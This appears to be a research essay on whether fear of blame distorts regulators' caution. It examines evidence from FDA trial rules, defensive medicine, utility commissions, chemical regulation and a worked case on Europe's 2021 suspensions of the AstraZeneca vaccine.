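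A bigger change is to the number of trials the FDA expects. For decades it generally relied on two successful trials, although a 1997 law allowed it to accept one with supporting evidence. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced in February that one trial plus such evidence would be the new default. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, but both have since left those posts. They acknowledge that a useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial but only a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. They argue that companies no longer test drugs at random, because biologists usually know how a drug is supposed to work and can check whether it does so in the body.

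Requiring two trials at 2.5% amounts to a threshold of about 0.06%, so where the FDA insisted on two, it was far stricter than 2.5% suggests. For diabetes, the best threshold is 1.3%, so changing the default from two trials to one takes the agency from much too strict to somewhat too lax, if one ignores the supporting evidence. The change matters less for cancer, because single trials already supported most approvals. Other fields had also moved partway toward single trials. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 new drugs were most often approved on the basis of one study.

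In June 2026 the FDA issued a revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). It lists the seriousness of the disease, its prevalence and the lack of other treatments among the reasons to accept a single trial. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the FDA may accept results that miss the 2.5% threshold, but 2.5% may be too weak when a drug was unlikely to work. Another law firm, McGuireWoods, says the flexibility applies to conditions that are serious or rare or that lack good treatments. In October the agency followed the draft with a new plan for reviewing drugs for rare diseases. Jensen (2026), in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, quotes an analyst who thinks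 the plan may leave investors with less of a "guessing game".

The Bayesian analysis recommends adjusting the threshold in both directions. Making one trial the default instead relaxes the standard for common and milder diseases too, unless reviewers ask for more. In BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, a former FDA division director warns that even one large trial may not show all of a drug's benefits and risks for a disease such as diabetes. European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001 if the results are exceptionally strong, but their leaders argued in September 2026 against making one trial a rigid default, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. Comments on the FDA's June draft closed on 22 September, and it was still a draft in early December.

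### The cost of saving a life

Most rules have no equivalent of the false-positive threshold, so economists look at what a rule costs for each life or year of life it saves. A government that cared only about preventing deaths would spend up to about the same amount per year of life on every rule. Otherwise it could save more people by moving money from expensive rules to cheap ones.

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published cost estimates for 587 measures in the United States, from vaccinations to emission controls. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for the control of toxic substances. Saving a year of life therefore cost about 147 times as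 much through the median toxin control as through the median medical measure.

The gap is probably too large to be an error, but it does not mean the government was spending money in those proportions, because the sample included measures that nobody had put into effect, as the law professor Lisa Heinzerling later pointed out. An agency that rejects a $10 billion measure is applying the test correctly. Counting only years of life also leaves out other benefits of controlling toxins, such as less non-fatal illness and cleaner rivers.

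Decisions that an agency actually made are more informative. In *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, Maureen Cropper and colleagues (1992) studied which uses of cancer-causing pesticides the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned and which it allowed in reviews between 1975 and 1989. They used a statistical model to estimate how the chance of a ban depended on the health risks, the economic benefits and who had sent in comments. The EPA was more likely to ban a use if the risks were higher and less likely if the benefits were larger, which is at least the direction we would expect if it was trying to prevent harm.

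The EPA's decisions implied that it was willing to impose costs of about $35 million to prevent one case of cancer among people who apply pesticides, several times what economists usually thought reasonable even for preventing a death. Among pesticides with similar measured risks and benefits, comments from growers' organisations made a ban less likely, while comments from environmental groups made one more likely. The EPA may have been trying to avoid criticism from these groups, but their comments may also have contained information about a pesticide that the researchers' measures of risk and benefit missed.

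In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (1999), Kip Viscusi and James Hamilton compared the EPA's clean-up standards and spending at 130 hazardous waste sites in its Superfund programme with the cancer risk at each site and the politics of the surrounding area. Risk influenced the EPA's decisions, but so did factors unrelated to it. The EPA tended to do more where local people were more likely to vote, and to be stricter about better-known chemicals.

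The spending was also badly matched to the danger. In *How Costly Is "Clean"?*, a companion study of 150 sites, Hamilton and Viscusi estimated that cleanup at most sites would prevent fewer than 0.1 cases of cancer per site, at a cost of over $100 million per case prevented. Spending a small share of the money at the few most dangerous sites would have prevented nearly all the cancers.

The influence of voters and of familiar chemicals looks more like blame avoidance than anything in the drug data does, since voters can punish officials and a notorious chemical makes a better news story. But officials could equally be responding to public demand. The results of Tengs and colleagues also fit poorly with a simple theory of visible harm. Someone who dies in a car crash is easy to identify, whereas hardly anyone can link a particular cancer to a trace chemical in the air or water. If officials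 were strict only where they expected to see victims, they should have been laxer about toxins than about crashes.

### Human challenge trials for COVID-19

The expected harms and benefits of the decision not to infect volunteers with COVID-19 in 2020 differed greatly in size. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give some people the vaccine and others a placebo, then wait for enough of them to catch the disease in daily life. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect the volunteers, so they need far fewer people and can get an answer within weeks. AI Impacts therefore estimates that such trials might have saved many thousands of lives.

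The danger to young volunteers was small. Andrew Levin and colleagues (2020) combined studies from many countries and estimated that COVID-19 killed about 1 in 10,000 infected 25-year-olds. If researchers had infected 100 volunteers of that age, the chance that one of them died would have been about 1%. Surgeons let people donate a kidney to a stranger, which carries a risk of death of about 3 in 10,000.

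Suppose the trial had a 1% chance of making a vaccine available sooner, and this would have saved 5,000 people. The expected benefit would still be 50 lives, against an expected loss of one hundredth of a life. Even if doctors had underestimated the danger to volunteers tenfold, the expected benefit would be 500 times the expected loss. Tens of thousands of people offered to take part through the campaign group 1Day Sooner.

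Britain eventually ran a challenge trial, starting in March 2021, to study how infection develops rather than whether a vaccine works. Researchers gave the virus to 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill (Ben Killingley and colleagues, 2022).

The ordinary trials also depended on people falling ill. In the main trial of the Pfizer vaccine, which enrolled over 43,000 people, 162 people in the placebo group caught COVID-19 a week or more after their second dose. Counting from the first dose, nine people in that group had severe cases. Some participants were old enough to be in much more danger than a healthy 25-year-old. But researchers had not infected anyone, and most of those who fell ill would presumably have caught the disease without the trial. A volunteer's death in a challenge trial would have been visible, unlike the deaths that a faster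 vaccine would have prevented.

But challenge trials also raise a serious ethical objection, beyond the fear of bad publicity. Doctors have a special duty to the people in their care, and most of us do not think they may endanger one patient whenever doing so would help more people. The Nuremberg Code, which judges drew up after the trial of Nazi doctors, forbids experiments where there is reason in advance to expect death or disabling injury, with a possible exception for researchers who experiment on themselves. Consent largely answers this objection, because volunteers accept the risk themselves rather than being sacrificed for others. In the spring of 2020, however, nobody could tell volunteers much about the long-term effects of infection, and doctors had no reliable treatment for volunteers who became seriously ill.

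Ethics boards do accept challenge trials for some other diseases. Researchers have long infected volunteers with malaria and cholera, which doctors can treat, and the FDA approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 based partly on a challenge trial. So the boards had a relevant difference in danger to consider when they were cautious about COVID-19, though they may have given it too much weight.

The estimate that the trial would have saved many thousands of lives is also uncertain. Researchers would have needed months to prepare a suitable strain of the virus and secure places to house infected volunteers. A trial in healthy young adults might have revealed little about protection for the old, and regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people before vaccinating millions. A death might also have put people off volunteering for research or accepting vaccines, which would have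 been a public harm as well as an embarrassment. But the expected loss among volunteers was so small that these problems would have to shrink the estimate enormously before the loss outweighed the benefit.

The caution seems likely to have been excessive relative to the expected harm, as blame avoidance would predict. A sincere belief that doctors must not deliberately infect healthy people would also lead to excessive caution. European governments faced a related choice in 2021, when they suspended a vaccine over rare blood clots.

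### Why a mismatch does not reveal the motive

A rule is badly calibrated if its strictness doesn't match the expected harm. Inferring a motive from that mismatch requires ruling out several other ways officials arrive at bad rules.

Regulators sometimes inherit a threshold. A reviewer who applies the 2.5% threshold to pancreatic cancer may never have considered whether it suits the disease, let alone whether they could be blamed at a congressional hearing. Fear of blame might explain why the threshold has lasted so long, since a convention is easier to defend than a judgement. But convenience or a wish to treat companies equally would explain it too.

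Officials may also have been instructed to consider something other than expected harm. The EPA generally orders a clean-up when the lifetime cancer risk to a highly exposed person is above 1 in 10,000, however many people face that risk. This makes preventing each cancer extremely expensive at sites where few people live. One can defend the rule by arguing that everyone is entitled to the same protection, even though it saves fewer lives for the money.

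When a regulator's strictest rules cover the most serious harms, that doesn't prove it is trying to prevent harm, either. The EPA was more likely to ban dangerous pesticides than mild ones, as an agency that cared about health would be. But dangerous pesticides also produce more victims and more angry headlines, so an agency that cared only about its reputation might have made many of the same decisions.

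## Compare decisions where exposure to blame differs

If two officials face the same danger but different amounts of blame and decide differently, the danger cannot explain the difference. Comparing such decisions is therefore the strongest test of whether fear of blame makes people cautious. Researchers also don't have to work out what the right decision would have been, which is the hardest part of comparing a rule with the harm it prevents.

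Decisions that involve similar danger but different exposure to blame are hard to find, because people usually face the heaviest penalties where the danger is greatest. One of the best examples comes from American military hospitals.

### Patients who cannot sue

The US Military Health System insures soldiers and their families. A soldier who receives negligent care in a military hospital cannot sue, but the soldier's wife can sue over her own care there, and either can sue over care in a civilian hospital. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* points out that few other settings allow some patients to sue but not similar patients.

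*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used these rules to measure how much extra care doctors give because they fear lawsuits. Soldiers tend to be fitter than their wives, and military hospitals may differ from civilian ones in many ways, so the paper studied closures of hospitals on military bases instead of simply comparing the two groups. A closure sends both soldiers and their families to civilian hospitals, but only the soldiers gain a right to sue. If doctors then treat the soldiers more intensively but not their families, fear of lawsuits is the likely reason.

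Frakes and Gruber estimate that military hospitals spend 5% less on patients who cannot sue, and they could detect no harm to those patients. Much of the saving appears to come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study. They call their evidence suggestive, and the study could have missed a small harm. The 5% also measures only the effect of lawsuits, because a military doctor whose patient dies still has to face superiors, colleagues and the family.

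Doctors who practise defensive medicine mostly do more than they need to, even though omission bias should make inaction feel safer. A doctor who orders an unnecessary scan is unlikely to get in trouble for it, while one who skips a scan and misses a tumour may end up in court. Fear of blame pushes people towards whatever they can defend afterwards, which is often another test for a doctor or another trial for a drug regulator.

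### Asking officials about themselves

Few officials have an immunity as clear as the one that covers military doctors, so researchers have asked officials directly about defensive decisions. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration for their paper *C. Y. A* ("cover your ass"). On average, managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component". Four in five reported at least one such decision, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions were defensive.

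The sample was far from random. The organisation had about 20,000 managers with staff under them, but the invitation probably reached only 1,500 to 2,700 people. The researchers sent it to the heads of sections, who were supposed to forward it to the managers below them, and so on down six levels. A head who expected embarrassing answers could choose not to forward it. Because of this, and because people tend to play down their own failings, Artinger and colleagues regard 2.5 as a conservative estimate.

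The estimate could also be too high. Managers who were fed up with defensive decisions may have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them. The question began with a statement that such decisions are frequent, which makes them easier to admit but also suggests which answer is expected. And a decision can be partly defensive and still be the best one for the organisation.

The managers' examples are mostly about office life. About 35% involved avoiding conflict, and another 19% involved giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager avoided a confrontation by keeping a senior colleague who was damaging the team, and parts of the service had stalled for 16 months as a result. Few managers worried much about legal consequences. These decisions are defensive, but they are very different from an official's decision to refuse a technology for fear of a public inquiry.

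The survey allows one comparison between managers with different exposure to blame. About a third said that elected politicians directly influenced their work. These managers reported no more defensive decisions than the others, though we might expect them to be more defensive. Many managers still named politics as a cause of defensive decisions, and Artinger and colleagues suspect that some were using it as a scapegoat.

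Defensive decisions were more common in teams that responded to a failure by looking for someone to blame. This is only a correlation, and a manager who has made many defensive decisions has a reason to describe the team as unforgiving. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) tested for causation in an experiment on 315 managers in a large organisation. The managers responded to scenarios that varied whether people in the team could safely admit mistakes without being punished and whether the leader was "authentic", roughly meaning open and true to stated principles. Managers made more defensive decisions when admitting mistakes was unsafe and the leader was not authentic. An authentic leader made up for the lack of safety, but made no further difference where the team was already safe.

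The researchers controlled the scenarios, so the experiment shows cause and effect, at least for what managers say they would do. They also estimated that defensive decisions cost the organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue. They call this a first estimate, and there are good reasons to be wary of it. In one survey that Artinger and colleagues cite in their paper on German managers, 93% of American doctors admitted to practising defensive medicine, and another source put its cost at about 30% of all US health spending. Yet taking away the right to sue reduced hospital spending by only 5%. The figures do not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that people who correctly report acting defensively can still badly misjudge how much it matters.

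Researchers can study Italian officials without relying on what the officials say about themselves. Italy's Court of Auditors can make officials personally repay money that the state loses through their gross negligence. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis use the insurance policies that officials can buy against such claims as evidence that defensive behaviour exists. They also compare how active the court has been with when public bodies invite bids for public works, to estimate how far fear of liability affects an important part of the economy.

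The insurance data are direct evidence that officials worry about liability, but weaker evidence that this worry changes their decisions, and officials with good insurance have less reason to let it. The tender data are closer to actual decisions, but the court may be most active where the administration was already slow or badly run. In 2020 Italy temporarily protected officials from claims for gross negligence when they had acted, but not when they had failed to act, evidently because legislators thought the old rules made doing nothing too safe.

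### It matters who can complain

Fear of blame should make a regulator lenient if its most likely critic is the company it regulates. Leaver tested this prediction on the US state commissions that regulate electricity prices.

When a company's costs fall, the commission should often open a *rate review*, a formal hearing that can reduce what the company charges. The company will complain publicly if the commission opens a review by mistake, but will keep the extra profit and stay quiet if the commission wrongly does nothing. Commissioners who doubt their own judgement are therefore safer from blame if they do nothing, even if they care about the public. Leaver calls this "minimal squawk" behaviour.

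A commissioner with a short term will soon need another job, and so has more reason to worry about looking incompetent. Longer terms should therefore lead to more reviews when costs are falling if fear of criticism is the problem, but to fewer if companies are corrupting the commissioners, because corrupt relationships take time to build.

Leaver examined 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. In the working-paper version of her study, regulators' terms of six years rather than five were associated with an increase of about 6 percentage points in a company's chance of facing a review in a given year. The increase was 12 points for companies whose costs had fallen most, and zero for those whose costs had risen most. This pattern fits regulators' fear of criticism better than capture by the companies.

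Each extra year was also associated with prices about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, which is probably a saving of about $6 a year for the average household. Leaver's figure of about $20 looks too high because Leaver assumes that a household used 105 million BTU of electricity a year, or about 31,000 kilowatt-hours, when the average American household in the 1980s used roughly 9,000.

Only five states changed the length of their terms during those years, so most of the evidence comes from comparing states that may differ in other ways. In those five states, nearly all of which shortened their terms, the share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990. In states that kept long terms, it fell from 57% to 25%. The difference is in the direction Leaver predicts, but with so few states it could be due to chance.

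The records also do not consistently show whether the commission or the company asked for a review. If companies had requested the extra reviews to raise their prices, longer terms should have gone with higher prices, but they went with lower ones. Commissioners with longer terms may also hold more reviews because they get better at it with experience. Leaver answers that the number of reviews dropped as soon as states shortened the terms, before commissioners could have lost any experience.

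*Oust the Louse*, a study of utility commissioners who leave office, provides some evidence on the other side. Removing commissioners appears to lower electricity prices later. Both findings could be true, because commissioners may be lenient with a company if they fear its criticism, and tough if they fear that politicians will sack them over high bills.

Leaver's commissioners are in much the same position as the official who had to decide on the virus experiment, although lives are not at stake in electricity pricing. Both hear immediately from the people they restrict and from almost nobody else.

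#### Two agencies and one chemical

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter developed a broader theory of how agencies respond to their critics in his work on the FDA. A good reputation brings an agency public support and more freedom from politicians, so the agency works hard to protect it. But an agency has several audiences, and they want different things. Carpenter advises anyone trying to explain a regulator's behaviour to "look at the audience, and look at the threats".

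*Organizational reputation and risk regulation* (Rimkutė, 2018) applies the theory to bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in food packaging. In 2011 the French food safety agency, ANSES, warned that BPA could affect health even at low doses, and France later banned it from all food packaging. In January 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that BPA posed no risk to consumers of any age at current levels of exposure. The agencies disagreed even though both had capable scientists.

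Rimkutė argues that ANSES and EFSA had different critics. In France, sixteen campaign groups petitioned for a total ban, and when the National Assembly voted on one, only two of about 350 members opposed it. ANSES had the most to lose by looking indifferent to the public's fears. EFSA was caught between campaigners who accused it of being too close to industry, companies that wanted it to stand by its earlier findings, and governments that disagreed with one another. It could not please them all, so its best defence was a scientific assessment that was hard to fault, and it spent almost three years on one.

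The comparison is appealing because the chemical was the same, but the evidence is thin. Rimkutė relied on documents, one public meeting and 13 interviews, only three with agency staff. She acknowledges not testing other explanations, such as industry capture or differences in how well the agencies were protected from politics.

The head of ANSES also disputed some of her facts. Rimkutė had written that the agency assessed only whether BPA could cause harm, not how likely it was to. Genet (2019), in *Regarding the publication of Dovilé Rimkute, ‘Organizational reputation and risk regulation’*, replied that ANSES had published a full risk assessment in 2013, and that she had relied on a press file from 2011. Genet was defending his own agency, but the objection is serious because the supposed difference in method was Rimkutė's main evidence that ANSES had put public protection ahead of scientific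 rigour.

Later events also make the French position look less like an overreaction. In 2023 EFSA concluded that BPA was a health concern after all and cut the daily intake it considered safe by a factor of 20,000. The European Union adopted its own ban on BPA in food packaging the following year. ANSES may still have been responding to public pressure in 2011 more than to the evidence, even if its position was right.

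Carpenter's theory is also hard to refute because it can explain a strict decision as an attempt to reassure a worried public and a permissive one as an attempt to impress scientists. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to say which audience an agency fears most before they know what it decided.

#### Six British risks

Pressure on regulators doesn't necessarily rise with the danger. Hood and Rothstein studied six British risks. Demands for openness had grown strongly for pesticide residues in food and water, benzene in the air, and child sex offenders released from prison. They had grown little for dangerous dogs, road accidents, and radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into homes.

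By official estimates, radon causes about 1,100 lung cancer deaths a year in the UK, yet nobody had to test a house for it. Pesticides in drinking water did have a limit, even though the government's scientific advisers thought most breaches of it were harmless. One possible reason for the difference is that nobody manufactures radon, so there is no obvious culprit.

Of the cases in the study, the history of those pesticides comes closest to a change in blame without a change in danger. A European law of 1980 allowed almost no pesticide in drinking water, and researchers soon found that English water often exceeded the limit. The state still owned the water suppliers, and ministers told them they could ignore the European limit as long as they met looser British ones. In 1989 the government privatised water supply in England and Wales. The new rules required water companies to test for pesticides,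 publish the results and deal with any breaches. The companies spent about £2 billion on this and passed the cost to their customers.

Privatisation did not make the pesticides in the water more dangerous, but it meant ministers were no longer directly responsible for supplying that water. Hood and Rothstein argue that the government therefore lost its interest in secrecy. That is plausible, although European law had required the stricter standard all along, and private monopolies would have needed a formal regulator anyway.

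Britain's target for benzene shows that a rule can protect officials without restricting anyone very much. Scientists had known for almost thirty years that benzene, which comes mainly from car exhausts, can cause cancer. In 1997 the British government set a target for it, to take effect in 2004. By then, the government expected cleaner engines and fuels to have solved most of the problem. It also made local councils responsible for checking air quality, and a council that missed the target could defend itself by producing a plan to meet it. Judging the government only by the existence of a target would make it seem much stricter than it was.

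### Blame for delay

The FDA's history shows that fear of blame has pushed the agency toward both more and less caution. In the 1950s it approved most new drugs within months of an application. According to the Harvard News Office, reviews slowed as the agency added checks after disasters such as thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. By 1991 the average review took 33 months.

AIDS campaigners then showed the public who was harmed by delays in approving drugs. In October 1988, about a thousand of them protested outside the FDA's headquarters. Many were young people who expected to die before the agency finished its reviews.

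In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which had drug companies pay fees so that the FDA could hire more staff. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews, after two decades without them. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the intended beneficiaries as drug companies and patients, especially organised ones. From 1997 the deadline was six months for the most important drugs and ten months for most others. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time had fallen to 19 months by 2001.

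The deadlines changed which mistakes people could see. Anyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and Congress can respond by cutting its funding, but a poor approval may not be discovered for years, if it ever is. Carpenter and colleagues argue that this puts an agency's short-term reputation for promptness in conflict with its long-term reputation for expertise.

The faster reviews could be due to the extra reviewers the fees paid for, rather than to blame. The timing of approvals is better evidence that blame mattered. Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. Extra staff would speed up reviews in general, but would not explain why so many finished in the last few weeks.

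It is much less clear whether the rush made drugs more dangerous. Carpenter and two other colleagues had reported in 2008 that drugs approved close to a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA objected that their data contained errors, and Carpenter admitted missing four or five of the agency's most serious warnings. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later received such a warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

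Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a handful could change the result considerably. Carpenter and colleagues' 2012 paper used more years of data and several measures of safety, and again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed it in *Time Enough for Safety* with what they considered cleaner data and controls for other differences between the drugs, and the link was no longer robust or statistically significant.

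Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Schick and his co-authors were economists at the FDA and Carpenter's own theory had predicted the link between approval near the deadline and later problems. That link could exist even if nobody rushed, because reviewers need longer to assess drugs with worrying data, and such drugs would tend both to reach the deadline and to cause trouble later. The deadlines almost certainly changed when the FDA approved drugs, but it is uncertain whether they led it to approve worse ones.

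If they did, the FDA of the 1990s took too little care because people could see the delay more easily than the danger. Its critics describe the opposite problem.

### How far the evidence goes

Only two of these studies give much reason to believe that changing exposure to blame changed decisions. Frakes and Gruber used hospital closures that the patients had not chosen, and the 2025 experiment varied the conditions directly, though only in hypothetical cases. Leaver's results fit her theory in some detail, but too few states changed their terms to rule out other differences between states as the cause. The German survey and the Italian tender data show only correlations. The accounts of BPA and British water are interpretations of a few events, and other interpretations are possible.

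The studies deal with hospital tests, electricity bills, public works, and products that harm people one at a time. None concerns a catastrophic risk, partly because the method needs many similar decisions. Researchers can compare thousands of hospital stays, but few people have ever decided whether to allow an experiment that could start a pandemic, and hardly any of them have been blamed for one.

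We can therefore be fairly confident that fear of blame affects ordinary decisions, but we have to rely on theory to say what it does to decisions about catastrophes.

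## A worked case: the AstraZeneca vaccine suspensions of 2021

In March 2021 most countries in the European Union stopped using AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, usually for a week or less, because a few recipients had developed rare and sometimes fatal blood clots. This is a good case for applying the tests together because about thirty governments had to decide within days on much the same evidence, and some of those involved were unusually frank about their reasons.

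### From the first reports to the restart

Austria withdrew one batch of the vaccine in early March after a recipient died with blood clots. On 11 March Denmark paused the vaccine entirely, but Germany did not follow. Germany's vaccine regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, responded in *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) that there was no evidence so far that the vaccine had caused a death in Denmark. Also on 11 March, Italy's medicines agency, AIFA, banned one batch, but on 14 March it said that alarm about the vaccine was "not justified" (AIFA 2021).

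The next day, Monday 15 March, Germany suspended the vaccine. Italy, France and Spain did the same within hours, according to DW's *Germany suspends use of AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021). *Information and vaccine hesitancy* lists 17 EU members that had suspended it by 16 March, although MedicalBrief's press round-up *Political blows to AstraZeneca vaccine may boost vax hesitancy* indicates that Austria and a few others had withdrawn only a single batch.

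On 18 March the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the whole EU, announced that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks. Germany and Italy resumed using the vaccine the following day, and most other countries soon did too, but Denmark and Norway never did.

### How dangerous the vaccine was

The German regulator acted on seven cases of an unusual illness. The patients had clots in the veins that drain the brain but also a shortage of platelets, which normally help blood to clot. According to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *FAQ* (2021), they were about 20 to 50 years old, and three had died.

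The table compares those cases with later counts. The second and third counts in the table come from the European Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) and *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine* (2021). The last is the British regulator's, which the German government cited in a reply to parliament, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Aussetzung der Impfung mit dem COVID-19-Impfstoff AstraZeneca* (2021).

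| Count | Rare clots | Deaths | People vaccinated | Clots per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 15 March | 7 | 3 | 1.6 million | 4.4 |
| Britain and the European Economic Area, EMA review of 18 March | 25 | 9 | 20 million | 1.3 |
| Britain and the European Economic Area, reports to 22 March | 86 | 18 | 25 million | 3.4 |
| Britain, reports to 31 March | 79 | 19 | 20 million (doses) | 4.0 |

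The German rate was very close to the later estimate of about four per million, though with only seven cases that was partly luck.

Other statistics at the time were more reassuring because they did not isolate the rare syndrome. *Why Countries Around the World Are Suspending Use of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 Vaccine* (Park, 2021) reported that AstraZeneca had counted 37 clots among 17 million recipients, far fewer than would normally occur in so many people. But those were clots in the deep veins and lungs, which are common enough to hide a rare syndrome in the total. The EMA also found fewer clots than expected overall. Among vaccinated people under 50, however, it had 12 reports of clots in the brain's veins, when about 1.35 would have been normal. It saw no similar excess in older people.

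Meanwhile, the World Health Organization was recording more than 20,000 COVID-19 deaths a week, or about 3,000 a day, in its European region, which includes Russia and Central Asia. The EMA's second review included 18 deaths in total. A three-day pause could affect only a small part of the COVID-19 toll, so the 18 deaths are better compared with the number that the missed injections would have prevented.

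### How many people died because of the pause

In *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2*, Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021) estimated that a three-day interruption would lead to about 260 extra deaths in Italy and 130 in France. They simulated 500 days of each country's epidemic a thousand times and compared deaths with and without the interruption. The estimate was higher for Italy because the virus was spreading faster there.

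To estimate deaths from the vaccine, they assumed that it caused six clots per million injections and that every clot was fatal. At 100,000 injections a day, three days of vaccination would then kill about two people in each country. Their summary table, however, lists the three-day pause beside 500 days of clot deaths, about 300 per country, which makes the two risks look much closer than they were. The table's figures of 9,000 deaths for Italy and 1,200 for France are for abandoning the vaccine for all 500 days.

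Faranda and colleagues assumed that each country vaccinates 100,000 people a day, that the vaccine protects 59% of them immediately, and that nobody uses any other vaccine. They ignored differences in age. In their model, vaccinators never make up the lost injections, so the whole campaign runs three days late. When they instead modelled vaccinators working at double speed for three days afterwards, the extra deaths fell by about half. They present their results as order-of-magnitude estimates. In a press release from AIP Publishing, Faranda repeated that the three-day figures are for a case with no replacement vaccine.

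In practice, other vaccines replaced some of the missed AstraZeneca doses. The German government told parliament that total daily vaccinations did not fall noticeably, because vaccinators used more of the other vaccines. It declined to estimate any deaths from the suspension, saying that nobody could isolate the effect of three days. The government had an obvious interest in that answer, but it was plausible that the missed doses could be given later. *Scoring my AstraZeneca predictions*, a blog post, points out that most European countries were short of doses rather than of capacity to inject them.

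We can roughly estimate the effect of the pause in Germany. Vaccinators gave about 97,000 AstraZeneca injections on 15 March, so the three-day pause postponed roughly 290,000. Germany was recording around 200 COVID-19 deaths a day in a population of 83 million. Assuming the people waiting were at average risk, we would expect the delay to cause only about two COVID-19 deaths among them, even if the vaccine worked perfectly and immediately. Infections they passed on would add to that. At the rate Germany had seen so far, the same injections would have caused about half a death from clots, and the pause mostly postponed that risk.

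The pause therefore probably caused more deaths than it prevented, but where countries caught up quickly, it may have caused a handful rather than hundreds. Some estimates of the harm made at the time were much too high. MedicalBrief quotes a French vaccination expert, Jean-François Timsit, as saying that vaccinating 100,000 people over 50 a day earlier would prevent 15 deaths. France was recording roughly 300 COVID-19 deaths a day and had about 27 million people over 50, so the number of deaths per day in a group of 100,000 would have been closer to one.

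### Signs that governments feared blame

The best evidence comes from Italy. Italy's medicines agency, AIFA, suspended the vaccine the day after calling the alarm unjustified. AIFA's *precautionary suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) mentioned no new danger and described the decision as "in line with similar measures adopted by other European countries". The agency's director, Nicola Magrini, then told the newspaper *la Repubblica* that "the choice is a political one". Segreti's *Suspension of AstraZeneca shots is ‘political decision’* reports that, in the same interview, Magrini called the vaccine safe and said Italy had suspended it because Germany, France and others had.

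Horowitz and Mueller (2021), in *Europe's Vaccine Suspension May Be Driven as Much by Politics as Science*, report that Germany's health minister telephoned his Italian counterpart, Roberto Speranza, to tell him that Germany was suspending the vaccine. Speranza then warned Prime Minister Mario Draghi that Italy would face unbearable public pressure if it alone used a vaccine that others considered too dangerous. This account comes from an unnamed Italian official. The French health minister, Olivier Véran, had said publicly that there was no reason to suspend the vaccine. A few days later, after Germany suspended it, he told parliament that France had to listen to the other European countries.

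Anna Durbin, a vaccine researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Park that "nobody wants to be the country that didn't stop" and then found out that the side effects were real. A minister who alone kept using the vaccine would have been easy to blame, because voters could see that neighbouring countries had stopped.

Italians could also identify the possible victims. ANSA's *AIFA stops AstraZeneca jab as precautionary measure* (2021) counted six deaths after vaccination, including those of a sailor, a policeman and a teacher, and reported that a woman from Naples was in critical condition. The agency stressed that nobody had shown the vaccine was responsible. Even so, Faranda and colleagues note that Italian authorities were investigating staff for suspected manslaughter after people they had injected later died. A judicial authority had also seized one batch across the country, and AIFA's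 letter (2021) shows that it could not lift its own ban on that batch without the authority's permission. On 1 April the government issued a decree protecting vaccinators who had followed the official instructions from prosecution.

### The case for pausing

Germany had better reasons. Its regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, had received more reports since 11 March, and on 15 March it discussed them with specialists in clotting, immunology and virology. According to the government's reply to parliament, the specialists supported a temporary suspension and suspected that patients' immune systems were causing the illness. The institute's *Temporary Suspension of Vaccination with COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) recommended the suspension because of a "striking accumulation" of this rare form of clot. The EMA had already scheduled its meeting for 18 March, so ministers could expect the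 pause to be short. The government also told parliament that legal considerations had played no relevant role.

In April the EMA concluded that the vaccine had a possible link to the syndrome, and later research confirmed the specialists' suspicion that the vaccine caused it. Doctors who know about the syndrome can watch for a severe headache some days after vaccination and treat the patient accordingly. In addition, vaccines go to healthy people, who have more reason than sick people to object to a rare fatal side effect.

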